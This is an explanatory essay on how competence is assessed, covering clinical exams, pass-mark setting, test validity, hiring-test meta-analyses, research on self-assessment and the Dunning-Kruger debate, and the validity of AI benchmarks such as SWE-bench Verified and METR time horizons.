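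The levels need different tests. A written exam can cover the bottom two. For the third, Ronald Harden and his colleagues at the University of Dundee developed the objective structured clinical examination in the 1970s. Students move round a circuit of stations, spending perhaps five or ten minutes at each. They may take a history from an actor, interpret an X-ray, or explain a diagnosis to a worried relative. The actors follow a script, and the examiners mark every student against the same checklist or rating scale. In older clinical exams, some students might have had easier patients and more lenient examiners than others.

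A station in such an exam is a work sample, a type of test also used in other professions. Blömeke and colleagues describe one in which a trainee physics teacher explains a phenomenon to a school pupil. The test designers fix the topic, the length of the session and the pupil's prompts, and leave everything else as it would be in a classroom. SWE-bench applies the same principle to software. People know when they are taking a work-sample test, however, and a student who washes her hands in front of an examiner may not do so at four in the morning when no one is watching.

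To assess the top of the pyramid, someone has to observe real work, and patients need protection while a trainee is still learning. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed a solution in 2005. He divided a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", which are whole units of work that a supervisor can hand over, such as looking after a patient following routine surgery. For each activity, a trainee moves through five levels:

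1. She watches but doesn't act.
2. She acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. She acts alone, with a supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. She acts without supervision.
5. She supervises others.

Supervisors move a trainee doctor up a level for an activity when enough of them have seen her do it well on enough occasions. She may be at level four for routine aftercare and level two for emergencies, so nobody has to decide whether she is a competent doctor in general. The result also includes how much help she needs, so "She can do this with a senior colleague down the corridor" is more exact than a mark out of ten.

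Supervisors who make these decisions need to know whether a trainee recognises her limits, as well as how skilled she is. A trainee at level three has to recognise when a case is beyond her and call for help, so a skilled trainee who never calls may deserve less trust than a weaker one who calls at the right moment. Supervisors can also misplace their trust by promoting someone because they like her or because the ward is short of staff. If they have seen her handle only easy cases, they have learned little about how she would handle a hard one.

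### Setting the pass mark

To judge competence from an exam score, examiners must decide which scores are high enough. One common way is the Angoff method, which William Angoff, an American test specialist, described in 1971. The examiners recruit judges who know the work well. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer it correctly.

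Suppose that three experienced electricians do this for a safety test with four questions, each worth one mark:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a circuit | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Choosing a cable | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Reading a test result | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Earthing an outbuilding | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **2.50** | **2.30** | **2.55** | **2.45** |

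Each judge's total is the mark they expect a borderline candidate to get. The pass mark is the average of the three totals, which is 2.45 out of 4, or about 61%. Scores are whole numbers, so a candidate needs three correct answers to pass.

The passing score depends on who the judges are. On a test of 100 questions with the same pattern of estimates, Judge B alone would require 58 correct answers and Judge C 64. Many boards therefore let the judges discuss their estimates, show them how real candidates did on each question, and ask them to estimate again. This usually brings the estimates closer together, though agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. The Angoff method can't find a standard independent of the judges' opinions, but it records those opinions for each question so that others can challenge them.

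Adding up marks also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A candidate could answer the last three questions correctly and pass without knowing how to isolate a circuit, which protects her from electrocution. Blömeke and colleagues treat whether this assumption holds for competence in general as an open research question. Some dimensions of competence may compensate for each other, while others may be so necessary that a person who falls below a minimum on one can't do the job at all. If examiners believe a skill is necessary in this way, they can require candidates to answer the questions on it correctly, whatever their total mark.

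### From a score to a claim about practice

A well-chosen pass mark is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Psychologists call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as clinical skill or command of English, a "construct". Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is said to measure. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the construct, as a written driving test leaves out steering, or by rewarding something else, as a vocabulary test for police officers rewards schooling.

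One way to check a measure is to see whether it agrees with other measures of the same quality. In Ethiopia in 1968, McClelland's team wanted to know how much English pupils had learned from American volunteer teachers. The team asked pupils to write short stories, rather than fill in blanks as in the usual test, and scored the complexity of the thoughts each pupil expressed correctly. This measure of fluency was related to success at work among Ethiopian adults, and to success at school. But people who scored higher on it tended to score lower on a test of English antonyms, so the two tests can't both be good measures of a person's ability to use English.

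The measurement researcher Michael Kane argued, in work published from the early 1990s onwards, that validity does not belong to a test as such. It belongs to what people conclude from the scores, and they reach their conclusions through a chain of inferences that can break at any link. Suppose that a medical student scores 70% on a clinical exam with 16 stations, and her school concludes that she is fit to treat patients. The school has made four inferences:

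1. **Scoring.** Her mark is a fair record of what she did at the stations. The school can check this by having a second examiner mark the same performance.
2. **Generalisation.** She would have scored about the same on a different set of stations. Evidence for this comes from comparing students' marks across stations.
3. **Extrapolation.** Students who do well at the stations also do well with real patients. To test this, the school needs records of how its graduates perform in practice.
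4. **Decision.** Performance at this level is good enough for the responsibility she will receive. This depends on the pass mark, and on the harm done by passing a bad doctor or failing a good one.

The second and third links are in tension. People who do well on one realistic task often do badly on the next, so examiners need many tasks to measure a person reliably. If scores on any two stations correlate at *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the total over *n* stations as *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of .2, one station has a reliability of .2, five have about .56 and sixteen have .8. A reliability of 1 would mean that a different set of stations would put the students in exactly the same order. Sixteen ten-minute stations take nearly three hours, and each needs its own examiner.

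In the same three hours, students could answer well over a hundred multiple-choice questions. Their total scores would probably generalise well to other multiple-choice questions, but the school would find it harder to show that the scores reflect how well students treat patients. Blömeke and colleagues describe the same trade-off in university exams. Realistic tasks take longer, so an exam can include fewer of them. Examiners also disagree more about how to mark complicated answers, and the parts of a long task depend on each other, while most statistical models of test scores assume they are independent.

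They recommend combining several formats and using statistical methods that separate the sources of inconsistency. One such method, generalizability theory, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the people tested and how much from the choice of tasks, the choice of examiners and the interactions among them. If an exam board finds that most of the inconsistency comes from the choice of tasks, it should add tasks, because training the examiners better would help little.

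### How well selection methods predict job performance

Kane's third link has been studied more in hiring than almost anywhere else. Researchers give people a test, wait for supervisors to rate their work (or collect ratings of people already in the job), and correlate the test scores with the ratings. They call this correlation "validity", a narrower use of the word than Kane's.

For many years, the standard figures for how well selection methods predict job performance came from Schmidt and Hunter (1998). *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* summarizes 85 years of research on 19 methods. Employers took the figures seriously, and the NSW Public Service Commission reprints them in *Validity of assessment methods in predicting job performance*, part of an Australian state government's guide for recruiters. It lists validities of .54 for work samples, .51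 for tests of cognitive ability, .18 for years of experience and .10 for years of education.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined research on hiring methods and concluded that these methods remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale, predicted performance best.

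| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 |

If two applicants are chosen at random, and scores and performance both follow bell curves, the applicant with the higher score will be the better worker about 67% of the time when the validity is .51 and about 60% of the time when it is .31. A coin toss would pick the better worker 50% of the time.

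Much of the gap comes from a statistical correction. Suppose test scores and supervisors' ratings correlate at .25 among a firm's employees. Supervisors rate inconsistently, which lowers the correlation. If the ratings have a reliability of .60, researchers correct for this by dividing .25 by the square root of .60, which gives .32.

They may then correct for range restriction. If the firm hired only people with high test scores, its employees differ less on the test than its applicants did, which makes the test look less useful than it was. Let *U* be the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. The usual formula multiplies the correlation *r* by *U* and divides the result by √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)). If *U* is 1.5, the formula raises .32 to .46, so most of the rise from .25 comes from this second step.

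The correction makes sense when a firm has used the test to choose its staff. But in many studies, researchers tested employees whom the firm had hired on other grounds. Their scores vary almost as much as those of applicants, so *U* is close to 1 and there is little to correct. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews applied large corrections to these studies too, and they recommend no correction unless there is credible evidence of how restricted the range was. Newer data also explain part of the change, especially for work samples.

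Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the case against correcting such studies for range restriction. Other critics object that the new estimate for cognitive ability ignores job complexity, since these tests may predict performance better in complex work. Leaving out the correction gives too low a figure where the range was restricted, while the old practice overestimated the correlation where it wasn't. Research from this century points to the lower end for cognitive ability. Across 153 samples totaling 40,740 people, the average correlation with job performance was .16 before corrections and .22 after them.

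A formula cannot correct for a bad measure of performance. McClelland cited a study of Chicago police in which Black officers whose superiors rated them highly also scored high on a scale of deference, while there was no such relationship among white officers. The higher a test's validity in predicting these ratings, the more it would have favored deferential Black officers.

According to the revised figures, cognitive tests predict job performance modestly, better than McClelland allowed but less well than their defenders had claimed for decades. Work samples, the method closest to his own proposal, predict it hardly any better.

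### Splitting skilled work into parts

Anyone who builds a test from an analysis of a job has to decide how finely to divide the job. McClelland recognized that his own method could divide it too finely. An American training project had identified more than 50 separate skills for one type of apprentice woodworker, including measuring angles and sharpening tools. The same project listed the manual skills of a service station attendant well but had found no simple way to measure whether the attendant was pleasant to customers. McClelland proposed also testing some broader competencies that matter in many jobs, such as communication and patience.

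*Making Competent Judgments of Competence* (Sadler, 2013) criticizes the way schools divide competence, a large, integrated characteristic, into small, identifiable elements. This gives students clear goals but makes the whole harder to see. Teachers can also coach students to pass each element separately, and those students may still lack the coordinated ability to do a complex task well. For example, an electrician might pass separate tests in choosing cables, reading test results and finding faults, none of which covers deciding what to do first and what to leave alone. That electrician could still struggle in an old house with an intermittent fault, three generations of wiring and an owner who can't be without power for long.

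The best argument for measuring the parts of competence separately is that a single verdict of "not yet competent" doesn't tell a trainee what to practise. Measuring the parts can show where the trainee is weak, and because each measurement is short, examiners can take many of them and get more consistent results. Blömeke and colleagues add that whether the parts amount to the whole is partly an empirical question. Researchers can measure both in the same people and see how well one predicts the other. They can also use statistical models to look for one general dimension across all the tasks while allowing for smaller, separate ones. If the general dimension is weak, a single score for competence is hard to defend.

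When examiners combine the two approaches by putting multiple-choice questions and realistic tasks on one scale, the far more numerous questions dominate the score unless the tasks are given more weight. Entrustable professional activities avoid this problem because the supervisor decides whether to trust the trainee with the whole activity, rather than combining judgments of its parts. If the answer is no, she can still identify the part that went wrong.

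## What studies of people show about self-assessment

A supervisor who lets a trainee doctor work alone relies on the trainee to recognise cases she can't handle. Psychologists and medical educators have studied this sort of judgement for decades, usually by comparing people's ratings of their own ability with a test score or an observer's opinion. The self-ratings agree only weakly with either measure. Researchers still argue about whether unskilled people are especially bad at judging themselves, and most of the debate concerns one set of experiments.

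### The Kruger and Dunning experiments

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them on how closely their ratings matched those of a panel of professional comedians. The other three used tests with definite right answers, covering logical reasoning (45 students), English grammar (84) and logic puzzles about cards (140). The students then estimated their percentile, the percentage of their peers who were below them.

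The quarter of students who were worst at judging jokes were at the 12th percentile on average, and they put themselves at the 58th. The other tests gave similar results:

| Test | Lowest quarter, actual percentile | Lowest quarter, own estimate | Highest quarter, actual percentile | Highest quarter, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
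| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

In every row, students in the lowest quarter gave themselves a lower rank than students in the highest quarter gave themselves, though the gap was much too small. Popular accounts often claim that the least able people think they are the best, which wasn't true of these students.

Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that, in some fields, people need the same knowledge to do well and to tell whether they have done well. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and then see nothing wrong with the sentence. Kruger and Dunning did not expect this in every field. A poor golfer can see that a shot went wrong, and few people think they can translate Slovenian proverbs.

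They tested the explanation in two ways. In the first, some weeks after the grammar test, they asked the students who had scored in the lowest and highest quarters to grade five other students' papers. The highest quarter's grades correlated at .66 with the true scores, and the lowest quarter's at .37. Seeing these papers didn't lead the lowest quarter to lower their opinion of their own work.

In the card study, half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, while the rest did an unrelated task. All the students then reviewed their own answers. The 19 low scorers who had the training lowered their average estimate of how many of the ten puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, much closer to the lowest quarter's actual average of 0.3. The 18 low scorers without training raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

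A percentile also depends on how well everyone else did. The top quarter in grammar estimated their number of correct answers almost exactly (16.9, against an actual 16.4) but put themselves 19 percentile points too low, apparently because they assumed that the others had done well too. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others.

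### The statistical objection

When two measures are imperfectly related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. The lowest scorers' estimates of themselves will therefore, on average, be less extreme than their scores. The Psychologist's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* adds that the usual analysis involves "double dipping", in which researchers use the same test score to sort people by ability and to calculate how wrong their estimates are. A student who was unlucky on the test goes into the lowest group and also appears to have overestimated herself.

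Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression to the mean alone should make the lowest and highest quarters of scorers equally wrong, whereas the lowest quarter's errors were nearly four times as large.

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, answered that the imbalance appears once one adds a second ingredient, people's general tendency to think themselves better than average. Suppose that all students, whatever their ability, estimate their percentile by the same rule, with the same amount of random error around it:

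estimate = 65 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50)

A group at the 12th percentile will rate itself at about the 54th, 42 points too high. A group at the 88th will rate itself at about the 76th, only 12 points too low. This reproduces the famous graph fairly well, even though the low scorers in the example have no special lack of self-knowledge. When Krueger and Mueller repeated the research, they found no evidence that differences in metacognitive skill explained the errors.

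A more direct test is to check whether weak performers' estimates are less accurate once the general trend is removed. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, did this for intelligence and found that people mispredicted their scores by the same amount at every level of ability. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, attributes this result to how they rescaled people's answers, so the study doesn't settle the question.

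Some of the original findings still hold. The students placed themselves too high on average, and their estimates were only loosely related to their scores. The training result is also hard to explain by regression, because the test scores were already fixed when the low scorers revised their estimates. It shows that learning to do a task can help people see their past mistakes. But it comes from 37 low scorers on one kind of puzzle, which almost none of them could solve, so it is weak evidence about people who are merely below average at their jobs.

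The graph also doesn't show that most unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill. One of the critics reports in Social Science Space that nearly 80% of the unskilled students in his team's research were fairly good at estimating their scores. A McGill University article about related research reports that experts misjudge themselves too, but over a narrower range. If so, skill improves self-assessment, but by much less than the graph suggests.

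### Self-ratings in ordinary skills and in medicine

Studies other than the Cornell experiments also find a low correlation between self-ratings and performance. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of students, employees, athletes or other groups, and found an average correlation of .29. By the same calculation as for hiring tests, if two people are picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating will be the better performer about 59% of the time.

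The figure varied with what people were rating. For skill in a foreign language it was .63, and for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's expression whether they are lying, it was .09. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of the difference. A language learner finds out constantly whether she has used the right word, but someone who wrongly believes a liar may never learn of it. (A later review of 67 studies, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, put the correlation for language lower, at .47.)

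Self-ratings also matched performance better when people rated a specific ability (an average correlation of .28) than when they rated themselves more generally (.18). Surprisingly, taking the test first hardly helped. Ratings made afterwards correlated with performance at .29, and ratings made beforehand at .27.

These correlations show whether people who rate themselves highly tend to perform well, but not whether people overrate themselves on average. They also understate self-knowledge when the test is unreliable. On a five-station clinical exam with a reliability of .56, even the ratings of students who knew their own skill perfectly would correlate at only about .75 with their marks.

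Doctors' self-ratings are often inaccurate, despite their long training and the harm their mistakes can cause. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam, an audit of patients' records or a supervisor's rating. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive one.

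In one of the 13, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in giving knee injections and then injected an artificial knee. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do (a correlation of −.25). In another, British general practitioners who cared for dying children listed what they needed to learn. They named medical topics but missed eight of the 11 most important needs that emerged from their diaries, such as ethics, communication and coping. By contrast, among doctors who diagnosed smallpox from case descriptions and photographs, those who felt more comfortable with the diagnosis scored higher.

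The count of 13 to seven is only a rough guide, because many of the studies were small and they measured such different things that Davis and colleagues didn't calculate an average. One of the seven "positive" studies found that doctors who thought themselves more sensitive to patients' hidden emotions were less accurate at diagnosing them. Still, nothing in the review suggests that a medical degree makes people good judges of their own skill.

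### Noticing trouble during a task

In most of this research, people judge their own overall ability. A doctor rarely needs to do that to treat a patient safely. She needs to notice that this rash looks odd, that she isn't sure of the dose, or that she should slow down. Eva and Regehr (2010), in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, call the overall judgment self-assessment and this kind of noticing self-monitoring.

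People do fairly well in experiments on self-monitoring. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which people answer general-knowledge questions and lose money for each wrong answer, but can decline to answer without penalty. They then go through the questions again and must answer every one. People are much less likely to be right on the questions they had declined, so they had some idea of what they didn't know. Eva and Regehr likewise found that learners who could skip questions tended to skip those they would have got wrong.

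Someone can be good at judging which of her answers are likely to be wrong and still misjudge her overall skill, because the two judgements draw on different evidence. During a diagnosis, a doctor can notice signs of trouble, such as an answer that comes slowly or a symptom that doesn't fit. To rate her skill at diagnosis in general, she has to remember hundreds of cases and weigh them fairly, and she may not know the outcomes of many of them. As Fraundorf and colleagues point out, a patient she misdiagnosed may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die, and she may never hear of her mistake. Consistent overconfidence also distorts self-monitoring less than it distorts an overall rating, since a doctor who is too sure of every diagnosis can still tell which ones are riskiest, like the coding agent that overrated its chances but sorted its jobs correctly.

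A large online experiment fits this account. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, about 3,400 people did a visual task with dots. Their average confidence in individual answers correlated with their accuracy, but their ratings of their overall performance did not (r = .03).

Self-monitoring fails when a mistake feels like a correct answer. Kruger and Dunning asked students to review their answers to the ten card puzzles and mark each one right or wrong. The low scorers without training judged only 3.5 of the ten correctly, fewer than the five expected from guessing. They had probably used the same wrong method throughout and had no reason to doubt any particular answer. So self-monitoring is most useful to people who already know enough to notice when a question is hard.

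The accuracy of self-assessment also depends on when people make it. People who have just studied something tend to mistake the ease of recalling it now for a sign that they will remember it. Fraundorf and colleagues report that predictions of later recall correlate at .42 with actual recall when people make them straight after studying, and at .75 when they wait. Self-assessment of professional skills may also become more accurate with time. *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill* (2026) found adequate self-monitoring six months after training, whereas an earlier study had found substantial overconfidence after two weeks. One possible reason is that skill fades faster than confidence at first, though the studies also differed in other ways.

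Noticing a problem helps only if the person acts on it. People ask for help more often when they are unsure, but even then they sometimes don't, because asking takes time and may make them look incompetent to colleagues.

### Professional codes and outside checks

Many professions require their members to stay within their competence. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, tells them to "recognise and work within the limits of your competence". The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires engineers to perform services "only in areas of their competence". The American Psychological Association has a similar rule for psychologists.

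A doctor who doesn't recognise a limit can break such a rule while believing she is keeping it. The engineers' and psychologists' codes reduce this problem by tying competence to education, training or experience, which other people can check. An engineer who has never designed a bridge doesn't have to judge how good she would be at it. But credentials are a crude measure of skill, because two engineers with the same degree and years of experience may differ greatly.

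Compulsory training still relies on self-assessment if professionals choose their own courses. A doctor may pick a subject she enjoys and already knows well, and the palliative care study suggests she may not know what she most needs to learn. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend more use of outside measures, especially for decisions about licences and patient safety. Exams and audits of patients' records can reveal gaps in knowledge and practice. For communication and professional conduct, which are harder to examine, they suggest ratings from several kinds of people who work with the doctor. They also cite the appraisal system in Britain's National Health Service, in which an outside appraiser guides the doctor's reflection on her own work.

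Employers can't avoid these checks by asking people how well they know their own limits. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* compared people's questionnaire answers about their self-monitoring with their results on reasoning and visual tests. More confident people generally claimed to monitor themselves better. Among equally confident people, those who claimed to monitor themselves better tended to perform worse on the tests.

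Outside checks can still use what people notice about themselves. Fraundorf and colleagues suggest letting doctors choose some of the topics on their low-stakes tests, since doctors may know where they struggle and which topics are irrelevant to their practice. In laboratory studies, people who chose what to study learned more than those who divided their time equally, but classroom studies found little or no benefit. Researchers don't yet know whether doctors choose better than an algorithm that uses their past results.

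## Testing AI systems with benchmarks, work samples and repeated trials

Professions use outside tests because people are poor judges of their own skill. Developers and buyers of AI systems also rely on outside tests, usually benchmarks, which are cheap to run and give a single score. To claim competence from that score, an evaluator has to make the same four inferences that a medical school makes about a student, ranging from whether the marking is fair to where to set the pass mark.

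### From a score to a claim of competence

GSM8K is a benchmark designed to measure multi-step reasoning. Its task is to answer short arithmetic word problems at primary-school level, and its metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the answer key. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined such choices in 445 benchmarks for language models. They screened 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, and 29 experts read the ones that remained. Nearly every paper had a weakness in how it got from the quality it set out to measure to its conclusion.

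A GSM8K problem requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model that sets the problem up correctly but multiplies wrongly gets no credit. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator for this reason. A model tested without one may score lower, even though the two scores seem to measure the same thing. Answer formats can also lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a structured format, such as JSON, and a model may produce the right answer but get the brackets wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills like arithmetic and formatting separately, so that evaluators can distinguish these errors from failures in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

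The choice of items can also mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large, awkward numbers, which are difficult for language models. Of the 445 benchmarks, 12.3% took their items entirely from data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks, which is the most straightforward way to justify a claim about the whole range.

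Chance also affects benchmark scores. If a model solves 80% of 500 randomly sampled items, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so another model that scores 82% may be no better. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

A well-sampled and correctly marked benchmark may still measure something other than its name suggests. Psychologists check for this by testing whether scores correlate with other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and much less with tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). If a reasoning benchmark ranks models in the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, it may add little to the quiz. Discriminant validity is hard to show because a generally capable model tends to do well on almost everything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks.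 In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar qualities.

The review's own measurements are imprecise too. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately on how to classify it. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including the set of bug-repair tasks that developers came to report regularly when launching models.

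### Faulty marking and leaked answers

That set is SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI created it in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained vague issues and tests that rejected good patches. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

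OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the issue didn't describe. One of these problems came from a patch that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

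The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. If the other problems are sound, an agent that repaired every bug exactly as described would score about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. The 84% is a rough estimate because nobody audited the remaining 362 problems, and some of their tests may let bad patches through.

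Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was a Django problem whose hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, a detail it could only have learned in training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original patch after being given a fragment of the issue as a hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID number.

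These are the most striking cases, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the leaks added. But they make any small difference between two high scores unreliable, because the better model may have remembered more. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. Such faults don't always lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 80% on SWE-bench Pro. If that score is for the same tasks, the model must have passed some of the faulty ones, either because their tests were lenient or because it had information that the tasks didn't supply.

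Fresh problems are the best protection against leaks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known security holes into working attacks. Because models might have read about the older holes, OpenAI built a second version from holes of the previous three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The recent holes may also be harder to exploit, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memory. A company that wants to test a coding agent can easily get fresh problems from its own unpublished bugs.

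### Ability, difficulty and the demands of a task

A raw score depends on how hard the items are as well as on how good the system is. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, separate the two. In the simplest version, each system has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

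When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if two units higher, and falls to 27% if one unit lower. A system with an ability of 1 would therefore score 73% on a benchmark whose items all have a difficulty of 0, and 27% on one whose items all have a difficulty of 2.

Researchers estimate each system's ability (θ) and each item's difficulty (*b*) together, from a table of which systems solved which items. A fuller version of the model multiplies θ − *b* by a number that measures how sharply an item separates strong systems from weak ones. If strong systems do no better on an item than weak ones, this number is close to zero, which is a reason to check the answer key. But the method can't distinguish a very hard item from a faulty one that nobody can pass without guessing a hidden function name.

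The simple model has two drawbacks for anyone choosing an agent. It gives each system a single ability score, so it predicts that a system strong enough for a hard item will very probably manage an easier one. Real systems are more uneven. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did far better on office tasks in retail than in car insurance. The model also can't predict how a system will do on a new job, because an item has no difficulty score until some systems have tried it.

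Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tackle both drawbacks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by using 18 written rubrics to rate what each test item demands. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the method to choose small sets of test items, lists dimensions such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model rates each item from 0 to 5 on each dimension, according to how much that ability contributes to success.

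Results on many rated items produce a profile for each AI system, showing how its success changes as each demand rises. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from these results to predict success from an item's ratings. The system's owner can then get a forecast for each job without relying on the system's own estimate. Suppose a new bug report rates 4 for logical reasoning and 1 for quantitative reasoning. If an agent has usually failed at level 4 in logical reasoning, the assessor will predict a low chance of success, even though no system has tried to fix this bug.

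The rubrics limit how accurate the forecast can be. They describe demands in terms that make sense to people, but a task may be hard for a machine for some other reason, such as a file in an unusual format. A language model also assigns the ratings, and it can misjudge what a task involves. *Scales++* includes "calibrating knowns and unknowns" as a dimension, so it treats awareness of one's own ignorance as something that some tasks demand more than others.

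### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. The method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software, from ones that take seconds to ones that take many hours.
2. Have skilled people do them and record their times, or estimate the times where nobody has.
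3. Run the AI system on every task and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve of success against human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

The time at that point is the system's 50% time horizon. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *s* is the steepness of the curve, the formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

This is an item response model in which the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon replaces ability. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long the system can work. The system may finish a task that takes a human four hours in minutes.

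On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The two figures come from one curve, and the gap between them arises because the curve is shallow. They imply a steepness of about 0.58, which gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
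| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans reduces the odds of success by only a third, so the task has to become almost eleven times shorter before the chance of success rises from 50% to 80%. With a steepness of 2, the 80% horizon would have been about 2 hours 25 minutes. The curve is shallow because human time only loosely predicts what is difficult for this model, which failed some short tasks and solved some long ones. At 99% success, the same curve would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure shouldn't be taken literally because it lies so far from where the curve was anchored, but it does show that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is little assurance of reliable work.

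Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set, adding longer tasks and, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, removing some flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, for the same models, the new set raised the estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

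Test conditions matter even more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of roughly three minutes.

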